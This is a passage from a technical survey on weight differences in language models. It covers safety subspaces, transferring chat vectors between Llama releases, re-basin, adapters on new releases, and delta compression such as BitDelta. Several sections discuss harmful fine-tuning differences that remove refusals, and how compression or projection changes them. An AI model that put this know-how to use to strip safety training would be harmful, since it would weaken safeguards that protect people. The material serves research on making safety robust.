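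The third test compares the directions of different weight changes. For each change, the researchers took enough leading directions to account for a set share of its size. If the two sets have k₁ and k₂ directions, stored as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Random subspaces of d-dimensional space overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. One of the changes they compared was the harmfully fine-tuned model minus the aligned model, which is a safety-removing difference. If safety had its own subspace, this difference should have overlapped most with the chat vector, since one removes refusals and the other adds them. In every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more. The strongest overlap was often between the harmful change and the one from mathematics training.

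The fourth test used activations. The researchers gave three versions of each model 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, recorded the activations for the last token the model generated, and calculated the same overlap at each layer. Activations from the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems.

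Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight tests with a different kind of safety training and one layer at a time, and got similar results. They also checked that the projections hadn't damaged general knowledge or made models refuse harmless requests. But their proxies for safety were imperfect, because the chat vector includes more than refusal and safety tuning from the base model lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54. They didn't project onto the directions of a safety vector like those that RESTA and LSSF use.

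### Whether the findings conflict

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a safety-removing difference and a chat vector each have 500 leading directions in a space of 4,096, and share exactly one direction that controls refusal. That direction adds 1/500, or 0.002, to an overlap that would be about 0.12 by chance, so the third and fourth tests would both miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has a stable subspace of its own, which people can edit without affecting anything else and which survives further fine-tuning. They think methods like Safe LoRA rely on this claim.

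Other work also points to a small control on top of something more diffuse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the activation directions for safety and for reasoning averaged only about 0.13 in magnitude but was consistently negative, so training a model to reason better tends to reduce safety slightly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that safety is sensitive to 8 weight directions and answering science questions to 11, so depending on a few directions isn't peculiar to safety. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) similarly found that the activation shift caused by alignment was only 1.9 to 2.7 times more concentrated than the shifts for ordinary contrasts, such as English and French.

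The location of safety also depends on how one looks for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four published methods for finding "safety regions", each with ten sets of harmful prompts. They couldn't reproduce one method. For the others, the part common to all ten regions was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72 of their combined total, and this share fell sharply when they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless requests. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 for the method that picks out individual neurons. Ten random choices of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so there does seem to be a shared core, but much of it also serves ordinary requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) found that safety and ordinary abilities were generally more entangled in the query and key matrices,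 which determine which words a model attends to, than in the other matrices.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

None of these studies splits a safety vector in two and tests both halves. *LSSF* comes closest, but it doesn't test the discarded part on its own. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests a way to make the split. It confines safety training to changes that leave a model's handling of general reasoning text alone. The same idea would work on a finished vector. Researchers could record the inputs K that each layer receives on a broad sample of ordinary text, then write the layer's part of the safety vector as

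δ_safe = δ_apart + δ_shared, where δ_apart K ≈ 0

Adding δ_apart would leave each layer's output on the sample of ordinary text almost unchanged, while δ_shared would contain the part of the weight difference that affects those outputs. Researchers would add each part, scaled to the same size, to several independently fine-tuned models that had lost some refusals, with a random vector as a control. They would then measure refusals of plain harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, and abilities that the sample text didn't cover.

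If safety is separable, δ_apart should restore nearly all safety behavior on every model, and δ_shared should do little for safety. If it is entangled, δ_apart should restore little, or work on only some models. The single-direction results make a mixed outcome more likely, with δ_apart restoring plain refusals but not much resistance to jailbreaks. A compact difference could then switch ordinary refusals on or off, but it wouldn't contain everything the model learned from safety training.

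## ParamΔ: moving a difference from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Developers replace their models every few months, so a weight difference calculated from one release would be more useful if it also worked on the next. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested this at Meta with two of the company's own releases. They subtracted the Llama 3 base model from Llama 3 Instruct, its chat version, and added the result to the Llama 3.1 base model with no further training:

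θ_new = θ_base(3.1) + (θ_instruct(3) − θ_base(3))

The term in brackets is Llama 3's chat vector, and the scaling coefficient is 1. Huang and colleagues had done the same with Llama 2, but they added the vector to versions of Llama 2 that had been trained further on Chinese text. ParamΔ adds it to Llama 3.1, the developer's next release.

### What Llama 3.1 gained

The table gives scores out of 100 for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MATH tests competition mathematics, API-Bank tests software tool use, and HumanEval tests coding.

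| | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 difference | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval | 32.3 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| 8B, MATH | 11.3 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 49.7 |
| 8B, API-Bank | 24.8 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| 8B, HumanEval | 27.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| 70B, IFEval | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| 70B, MATH | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| 70B, API-Bank | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
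| 70B, HumanEval | 39.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

Adding the weight difference took the 8B Llama 3.1 base model from following instructions poorly to following them slightly better than Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained in the ordinary way. In mathematics the model scored only 28.9, compared with 49.7 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and 27.6 for Llama 3 Instruct. The difference therefore gave the new base model about as much mathematical skill as Llama 3's post-training had added, while Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 added more.

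Cao and colleagues report that the 70B ParamΔ model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance on average. By the same calculation over their twelve benchmarks, Llama 3 Instruct also reaches 95%, so adding the difference to the new base model gave no average gain over the old chat model at this size. At 8B, the ParamΔ model reaches 90% and Llama 3 Instruct 89%. The experiment is strong evidence that the effects of post-training transfer almost intact, but weak evidence that the resulting model benefits from the new base model's improvements.

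A smaller experiment tests the second point better. The researchers briefly trained the Llama 3.1 base model on a made-up biography of a neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, then added a post-training difference. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography correctly, while Llama 3.1 Instruct answered none correctly. Most other scores stayed within a few points of Llama 3.1 Instruct's, but the 8B model's score fell from 69.5 to 60.4 on coding and from 67.9 to 56.5 on a second test of tool use.

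The difference can also come from a model built by someone other than the developer. The researchers subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 8B base model from those of a medical model that outsiders had built on it, then added the result to the Llama 3.1 base model. The new model averaged 89.8 over six medical exams, compared with 93.0 for the original medical model and 77.5 for Llama 3 Instruct.

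Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, independently ran the same Llama experiment at 8B and also ran it in reverse. Adding the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base model gave 29.9 on MATH, compared with 50.3 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3 base model gave 44.7, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3 Instruct. On MATH, the score depended much more on which difference they added than on which base model received it.

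Cao and colleagues also suggest a rule for predicting the score f of a combined model:

f(new) ≈ f(base 3.1) + f(instruct 3) − f(base 3)

Over more than 500 measurements at each size, the fit accounts for over 99% of the variation. For the 8B model, it predicts 28.5 on MATH, where the real score was 28.9, and 58.5 on IFEval, where the real score was 72.3. The fit looks better than the individual predictions partly because the scores range from near zero to above 90, so even a rough rule explains most of the variation.

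### Did the refusals move too?

The ParamΔ experiments don't test this. The twelve benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, reasoning, following instructions, coding, mathematics and tool use. None contains a harmful request, and Cao and colleagues report no separate safety test. The benchmarks Lin and colleagues used for the Llama transfer also measure only ability.

Refusal behavior probably transferred to Llama 3.1, as it did when Huang and colleagues added Llama 2's chat vector to Chinese models, but high scores on IFEval and MATH don't confirm this.

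Cao and colleagues scaled the difference by coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 and found that ability hardly changed, with a shallow peak near 1. But when Huang and colleagues halved the chat vector for a Chinese model, the model lost most of its safety and much of its chat ability. Ability scores alone can therefore mislead about how much of the difference to add, and the flat curve for Llama 3.1 may not hold for other models.

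A safety vector also differs from the vector in ParamΔ because it is the difference between two chat models and is added to a third, whereas ParamΔ adds a chat vector to a base model. In the closest match among these experiments, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, subtracted the original Llama 3 Instruct each time, and added the result to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Differences between chat models can therefore still work on a later release, but these results don't establish whether one that affects refusal would, since Llama 3.1 Instruct had its own safety training.

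### Related starting weights

Cao and colleagues require the models to be "homologous", meaning that they have the same tokenizer and the same configuration (number of layers, attention heads and dimensions). A different tokenizer would cause the vocabulary mismatch that Ricoh's researchers had to fix.

These two conditions aren't enough. Lin and colleagues tested whether it also matters how closely related the starting weights are. They used OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of pre-training. They fine-tuned five of these checkpoints on the same mathematics data and added each resulting weight difference to the other four checkpoints. The first three checkpoints come from the main stage of pre-training, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two come from a short second stage on selected web pages and scientific and mathematical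 text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Difference taken from | Added to 1 | Added to 2 | Added to 3 | Added to 4 | Added to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
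| Checkpoint 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Adding the difference from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5 worked better than training checkpoint 5 directly. Adding the difference from checkpoint 1 cut checkpoint 5's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%, so a difference can fail to transfer even when the two models share an architecture and tokenizer and one descends from the other.

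The number of training steps between two checkpoints is also a poor guide to whether a weight difference from one will help the other. The difference from checkpoint 1 helped checkpoint 3, which is 629,000 steps away, but the difference from checkpoint 4 didn't help checkpoint 3 at all, though they are only 6,000 steps apart. The second stage of training used different text and greatly changed the model's mathematical ability, so what a model learned between two releases may matter more than how long it trained.

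Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best within a region where models on the straight line between two others also perform well, the property that Horoi and colleagues gave as a reason merging works. They also conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred difference. Their table can't fully separate these explanations, because the two strongest models, checkpoints 4 and 5, are also each other's nearest neighbours.

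Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, measured error along such lines by blending a base model's weights with those of its post-trained versions in varying proportions, and found no sharp rise. This fits their main experiment, in which they removed about half the layers of a Qwen3 base model, trained the shortened model to imitate the full one, and recorded how its weights changed. Adding that change to equally shortened versions of three post-trained Qwen3 models worked about as well on mathematics as training each one separately, but the method was less reliable in the Olmo and Llama families. Like the chat vector, it needs the exact base model behind each post-trained version.

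### Differences trained on different data

Cao and colleagues measured the angles between the weight differences of several Llama and Qwen models. DeepSeek had trained one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate its reasoning model R1. The resulting weight difference was nearly perpendicular to Llama 3.1's own chat vector, with a cosine similarity close to zero. The medical model's difference was also nearly perpendicular to the chat vectors, but the chat vectors of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were noticeably similar to each other. The researchers attribute this similarity to overlap in Meta's post-training data, and propose that training on unrelated material changes the weights in perpendicular directions.

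As with Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors, the near-right angles are weak evidence, because random directions would give them too. The similarity between the two chat vectors is more informative. It also helps explain why ParamΔ works, since the difference that the researchers added to Llama 3.1 resembled the one that Meta's own training had produced in that model.

Some of the angle may come from the training method rather than the data, because DeepSeek's model learned by imitating another model, while Meta's post-training also used human preferences. Like the subspace overlaps in the previous section, the angle between two whole differences can also fail to reflect the few directions that control refusal.

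Perpendicular differences should interfere less when added together. Cao and colleagues tried adding half the medical difference and half of Llama 3.1's chat vector to the Llama 3.1 base model. Compared with adding the full medical difference alone, this raised the MATH score from 24.4 to 40.8 and the IFEval score from 75.4 to 82.3, but lowered the average over the six medical exams from 89.8 to 84.1. Halving the medical difference was likely to reduce medical skill somewhat even without interference.

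### Re-basin: reordering the difference

In the two-weight example from the first section, adding the original difference to a separately trained model whose neurons were swapped gave the wrong weights. Swapping the two entries of the difference first, from (−0.20, +0.30) to (+0.30, −0.20), would have fixed this. Re-basin methods search for the right reordering in real networks.

Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's output unchanged as long as the next layer undoes it. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, then

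W′₁ = P W₁, W′₂ = W₂ Pᵀ

(and the first layer's bias terms move with its rows). Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, search for the reorderings that bring an old base model A as close as possible to a new one, B. They then apply the same reorderings, written π, to the task vector τ that came from A:

θ_new = θ_B + απ(τ)

The search is harder in transformers because their attention layers have several parallel heads, and shuffling neurons between heads would break them. The method first pairs each head in A with a head in B by comparing singular values, which don't depend on row or column order, and then reorders the neurons within each pair. It needs no data or training, and one search covers every task vector from A.

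The researchers tested the reordering on two CLIP image models with the same architecture and different pre-training data. Adding the old task vector unchanged lowered accuracy on all four image tasks, by as much as 22 points for reading house numbers. The reordered vector raised accuracy on all four, but only by 0.2 to 5 points. On satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.0%, while the fine-tuned source model scored above 95%. The reordering was better at preventing damage than at raising accuracy. On a separate set of general images, the unchanged house-number vector lowered the new model's accuracy by 16.5 points, and the reordered one lowered it by 0.5. On four text tasks, the reordered vector added 2.5 to 6.5 points to starting scores of 41% to 55%.

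The researchers think a modest amount of data could recover most of the remaining gain. When they used ten labelled images per class to set a separate strength for each layer, the gains for house numbers and satellite photographs rose to about 10 points, still far short of fine-tuning.

### Bilinear coordinate alignment: changing the shape

A reordering can't help when the new model has wider layers, because the difference then has too few rows and columns. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, start from how a difference comes about. In plain gradient descent, each training step t changes a layer's weights by the product of two things: the layer's input x, and the gradient g, which measures how the error would respond to a change in the layer's output. With a step size η, the finished difference is the sum of these products:

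τ_A = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

If model B represents similar things in different coordinates, a translation has to convert both the inputs and the gradients. The researchers run a small set of examples through both models and find the rotation-like map R_in that best turns A's inputs into B's, and another, R_out, that does the same for the gradients. The translated difference is

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

If A's layer has 3 inputs and B's has 4, R_in has 3 rows and 4 columns, and the product has B's shape. When the models also differ in number of layers, the researchers match layers by relative depth.

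The experiments tested the method on eight image tasks with CLIP models. The table gives average accuracy. Where the shapes differed, plain addition filled the missing entries with zeros.

| Receiving model | Untouched | Plain addition | Re-basin | Bilinear alignment | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different pre-training data | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.7% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
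| Wider | 57.7% | 53.8% | – | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| Wider and deeper | 73.0% | 73.0% | – | 83.2% | 94.7% |

The published average for the untouched wider and deeper model is 70.3%, but its eight results average 73.0%. Bilinear alignment recovered 58% of the gain from direct fine-tuning in the first row, 54% in the second and 47% in the third. Re-basin recovered 5% in the first row. The comparison isn't quite even, because re-basin used no data, while bilinear alignment used five labelled examples per class in the first row and 100 examples per task in the others.

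The method also worked between two sizes of Google's T5, though the researchers transferred only the encoder and trained a simple classifier on top. With 200 examples, the smaller model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, compared with 86.8% for full fine-tuning.

Son and colleagues expect problems when the two models have very different architectures or tokenizers. They also warn that a transferred difference could carry over the source model's biases or unsafe behaviour, and recommend testing the resulting model as carefully as a directly fine-tuned one. Neither their tests nor the re-basin tests cover refusal.

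### Adapters on a new base model

An adapter's product BA is a weight difference, so moving it to a new release is the same operation. If W is the matrix that someone trained the adapter on and W′ is the new release's, the result is

W′ + BA = W + (W′ − W) + BA

The adapter update BA was trained to work with W, without accounting for W′ − W. Every condition on weight differences obtained by subtraction therefore also applies to adapters. An adapter that leaves the embedding and output layers unchanged is a partial exception, because it avoids adding one token's changes to another token's row.

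Mismatched weight shapes can make a transfer impossible. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade to a base model that has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and a larger vocabulary with different token numbering. An adapter for the old model does not fit the new one.

In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) moved adapters between real releases with matching shapes, from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and from InternLM2 to InternLM2.5, all with 7 billion parameters. GSM8K, in the table, is a set of grade-school math problems.

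| Model and test | Old adapter, old model | Old adapter, new model | New adapter, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | 44.1% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 62.8% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| InternLM, GSM8K | 74.4% | 39.5% | 79.6% |
| InternLM, MATH | 28.9% | 25.3% | 39.1% |
| InternLM, HumanEval | 47.6% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

The mathematics adapters lost about half their accuracy on GSM8K, while the coding adapters did better on the new models than on the old ones. Part of the coding gain may come from the new base models, but the researchers don't list those models' scores without an adapter, so we can't tell how much.

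To find the cause, they fine-tuned the old and new models on the same data. The attention layers of the two models then behaved alike, but the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's knowledge, did not. They therefore trained new adapters while randomly switching off parts of the feed-forward layers, so that the adapters would rely on them less. On Qwen2.5, such an adapter scored 84.6% on GSM8K without retraining, almost the same as an adapter trained on Qwen2.5 itself. This method can't be used on a difference between two published checkpoints, which involves no adapter training, and Cao and colleagues found that post-training changes the feed-forward layers more than the attention layers. For image generators, *LoRA-X* (2025) instead limits the adapter to strengthening or weakening features that the base model already has.

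Smaller updates do less harm to old adapters. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, imitated a new release by training Mistral 7B further on a public dataset, then reused adapters from the original model. On six of seven tasks the old adapters came within about 1.5 points of new ones, and on GSM8K they did better, at 41.3% against 35.0%. The researchers' explanation is that the old and new adapters differ by very little compared with the size of the whole model. That argument is weak, because an adapter is also tiny compared with the model and still changes what it does. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of text in turn and found that an old adapter always did worse than on its original model, though still better than no adapter. It worked best after the last round, on news articles, even though the model had by then received the most additional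 training. They suggest that news resembles Llama's original training text, which again points to the kind of training mattering more than the amount.

None of these experiments compares a subtracted difference with an adapter trained on the same data by moving both between the same two releases. The Llama results for full differences look better than the Qwen and InternLM results for adapters, but the releases, tasks and update sizes all differ. Horoi and colleagues found that merging damages adapters more than fully fine-tuned models, but their models shared one base and they did not test a new release. There is even less evidence about refusal, because none of these transfers between releases included a measurement of unsafe answers.

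## How large a weight difference is, from Vicuna's release to low-rank adapters

In March 2023 LMSYS, a team of university researchers, announced Vicuna, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training cost around $300 and that the weights were available for non-commercial use. The downloadable files held Vicuna's weights minus LLaMA's, so users had to get LLaMA first and add the two together. In the notes to FastChat, their software for running chatbots, the developers explain that they did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license". A complete Vicuna checkpoint would have been a lightly altered copy of LLaMA, which Meta had licensed on its own non-commercial terms. StableVicuna, a later model, also came as a difference, according to the European Open Source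 AI Index. LMSYS dropped the practice within three months, releasing version 1.3 of Vicuna as complete weights in June 2023, although it was still built on the first LLaMA.

In the *Vicuna Model Card*, LMSYS warn that nobody can use the difference directly. Each number in it records only how far one weight moved, so finding the new weight requires the original. A difference of −0.20 could take a weight from 0.50 to 0.30 or from 0.90 to 0.70. Someone who loaded the difference as a model would get a network of tiny numbers with none of LLaMA's knowledge of language. This also protected LLaMA, since nobody could work out its weights from the difference alone.

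### As large as the model itself

A weight difference is as large as the checkpoints it comes from, because it has one entry for every weight and a small number takes as many bytes as a large one. Most checkpoints use two bytes per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB, and so does its difference from another checkpoint. According to the FastChat notes, rebuilding the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna needed about 60 GB of memory, which is roughly what it takes to hold two 26 GB models at once.

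For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the two thin matrices of a rank-*r* adapter hold

r(d + k)

numbers, where the full difference has d × k. The table applies this to one matrix of a size common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number except in the one-bit row.

| Stored change to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 16,777,216 | 33.6 MB |
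| One-bit difference | 16,777,216 signs and a scale | 2.1 MB |
| Rank 128 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 MB |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.26 MB |
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.016 MB |

A rank-16 adapter for 64 such matrices, two in each of 32 layers, has about 8.4 million numbers and takes about 17 MB, roughly a thousandth of the full difference. Many adapters cover more matrices. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes adapting every attention and feed-forward matrix as best practice, which makes the file several times larger but still under 1% of the model at rank 16. An adapter grows with its rank, and at rank 2,048 an adapter for one of these matrices is as large as the full difference for that matrix.

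### One bit per weight

The one-bit row in the table comes from a different idea, which is to keep every entry of the difference but store each one very crudely. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, keep only the sign of each entry, plus one scale factor α for the whole matrix:

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

Setting α to the average of the entries' absolute values minimizes the squared error between Δ̂ and Δ. In the two-weight example from the first section, the difference (−0.20, +0.30) is stored as the signs (−, +) and α = 0.25, which give (−0.25, +0.25). Adding this to the sibling model gives (0.30, 0.00), while the exact difference gives (0.35, 0.05). BitDelta then adjusts each α slightly, using a small sample of ordinary web text, until the rebuilt model's outputs are close to the fine-tuned model's. The difference between Llama 2 7B and its chat version shrinks from 13.5 GB to 1.24 GB.

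Using a single scale assumes that fine-tuning changed all the weights in a matrix by about the same amount. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) uses a separate scale for each row or each column, whichever reproduces the layer's output better. The table gives the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

| Fine-tuned model | Full checkpoint | One scale per matrix | One scale per row or column | Size of the last |
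|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.26% | 69.95% | 70.23% | 2.98 GB |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.34% | 71.05% | 71.71% | 4.77 GB |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.74% | 71.06% | 71.00% | 3.77 GB |

The full Llama 3.1 checkpoint is about 5.2 times as large as its compressed difference, well short of the 16 times expected from storing each weight in one bit instead of 16. The ratio is lower because the method doesn't compress the embedding and output layers, which hold about 1.05 billion weights for a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. These layers take 2.1 GB at two bytes per weight, while the other 7 billion weights take 0.87 GB at one bit each, so most of the file is uncompressed. BitDelta shrinks Llama 2's difference further because Llama 2 has a much smaller vocabulary.

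The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. All three compressed models score higher than their originals, by a point at most, though compression shouldn't improve a model. The tests probably measure what the base model already knew. On a similar set of tests, Llama 2 7B's base model scored 60.5 and its chat version 59.8. The BitDelta team warn that good scores on those tests may come more from the base model than from the compression, so they rely on tests where the base model does badly. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov include no such test, and no harmful requests.

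In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how one-bit compression affects refusals by compressing the differences between aligned models and copies they had deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful. As judged by GPT-4, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 24% of test prompts with the full difference, 2% with the one-bit difference and none before fine-tuning. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model instead of the difference left the rate at 24%. The one-bit difference still kept some of the effects of fine-tuning, because the model answered 53.0% of trivia questions correctly, against 56.0% with the full difference and 48.2% before fine-tuning.

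That helps a company that serves many customers' fine-tuned models and compresses the differences to save memory. It helps much less against someone who deliberately publishes a safety-removing difference, since they can publish it uncompressed. The effect was also weaker for Mistral 7B, which started at 37% before fine-tuning, rose to 93% after it, and fell only to 69% with compression. The researchers suggest that Mistral is more fragile because its safety relies on a fixed instruction placed before the conversation.

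Another way to shrink a difference is to drop most of its entries, as DARE does. How much can be dropped varies a lot between models. In *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) dropped 99.8% of the entries for two small language models fine-tuned on eight tasks. Flan-T5's average score fell from 86.4 to 84.0, while RoBERTa's fell from 85.6 to 44.5. They recovered part of the loss by first moving the base model towards the average of all the fine-tuned models, which left smaller differences to store.

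### From a difference to an adapter

Singular value decomposition, which researchers use to look for safety directions, can also turn a full difference into an adapter. With its rank-1 pieces in order of size, the difference is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Stopping after *r* pieces leaves a matrix of rank *r*. By a theorem of Eckart and Young from 1936, no other matrix of that rank is closer to ΔW in squared error. Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, proposed storing fine-tuned models this way. Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, at Amazon, split each singular value evenly between two thin matrices, so the result has the same form as a trained adapter:

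B = U_r Σ_r^½, A = Σ_r^½ V_rᵀ

The share of the difference that survives is

E_r = (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

which Vasani and colleagues call the preserved energy. If a matrix has two singular values, 0.3 and 0.1, the first piece alone keeps 0.09/0.10, or 90%.

They tested this on Amazon's Nova models, fine-tuned on five tasks such as answering questions about financial tables and medicine. At rank 32, the adapters kept only 35% to 44% of the weight difference's energy, yet mostly scored within a point or two of the full fine-tuned model, and sometimes above it. In a matrix with 4,096 equally important directions, 32 of them would hold less than 1% of the energy, so these differences are quite concentrated, though the rest of their energy is spread over many directions.

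The tasks were narrow, though, which probably helped. The test prompts gave no instructions on how to format the answer, so the base models scored close to zero on several tasks. Much of what fine-tuning taught must have been the format, which is simple to learn. The loss is clearer under a stricter measure. On the financial questions, the share of exactly matching answers from the largest model fell from 62.5% to 55.2% at rank 32. Energy was also an unreliable guide to performance. On one task the largest model scored 100% at rank 32 but 50% at rank 512, the same as before fine-tuning.

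The loss is severe for a chat model. BitDelta truncated the difference between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, then tuned the result on web text, as it did with its own method. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Added to Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Full difference | 45.3% | 22.7% | 6.56 |
| One-bit difference | 45.0% | 20.2% | 6.47 |
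| Rank 128 | 43.3% | 11.8% | 5.85 |
| Rank 16 | 42.4% | 5.1% | 4.99 |

The rank-128 version takes up as much space as the one-bit version and does worse on every test. Adding the rank-16 version makes the model worse at mathematics than the base model alone.

*Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of compression. It stores the two largest directions of each matrix at 8 bits per number, the next 32 at 3 bits, and as many of the rest as will fit at 2 bits. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this fits about 1,000 directions into the space that 128 take at full precision. The table compares each kind of compression alone with the combination, all at one-sixteenth of the original size. The safety test is multiple choice, so it measures whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses.

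| Model with 7 billion parameters | Base | Full difference | Low rank | One bit | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model, GSM8K | 11.0% | 55.2% | 43.2% | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| Coding model, HumanEval | 38.4% | 70.7% | 56.7% | 57.3% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, safety questions | 41.7% | 59.5% | 55.4% | 59.3% | 59.8% |

The low-rank version lost about a quarter of the gain on the safety questions, while the one-bit version lost almost nothing. This seems at odds with the finding that one-bit compression undid most of the harm in Llama 2's harmful differences. Choosing a safe answer and refusing a request may depend on different parts of the weights, or a brief harmful fine-tuning may change the weights less than Meta's long post-training did. Nobody seems to have compared the two cases directly.

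### Broad training and narrow edits

The long tail comes from the breadth of the training. Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics and found that the weight differences had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, and that the ranks grew during training. The BitDelta team reports that the difference between Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 also has a fairly high rank.

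Adapters trained on the same coding examples show how much the tail matters. They solved 35.8% of HumanEval problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, about the same as full fine-tuning at 49.7%. On a general mix of instructions and conversations, however, even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. Truncating Llama 2's chat difference to rank 16 ruined its chat quality, so it matters whether rank is limited during training or afterwards. Adapter training can find a solution that fits into a few directions, while truncation discards part of a solution that was free to use all of them.

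Training an adapter isn't always better, though. Ping and colleagues fine-tuned a model in full, truncated the weight difference to rank 128, and also trained a rank-128 adapter on the same data. The trained adapter did better on GSM8K (58.3% against 54.8%), but the truncated difference did better on HumanEval (26.2% against 17.6%). In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that trained adapters give the modified matrix new, prominent directions that full fine-tuning doesn't, and traced much of what the models forgot to those directions.

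Training that rewards preferred answers, the usual way to teach refusals, seems to concentrate its effect in a few directions of the weight change. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight changes from such training into the 16 strongest directions and the remainder. Added alone, the strongest directions produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the remainder produced little. But a model restricted to the strongest directions during training didn't reach the full result, particularly on unfamiliar problems. The tasks had checkable answers and didn't involve refusal, so the result only hints at how much of a safety vector's effect would remain after truncation.

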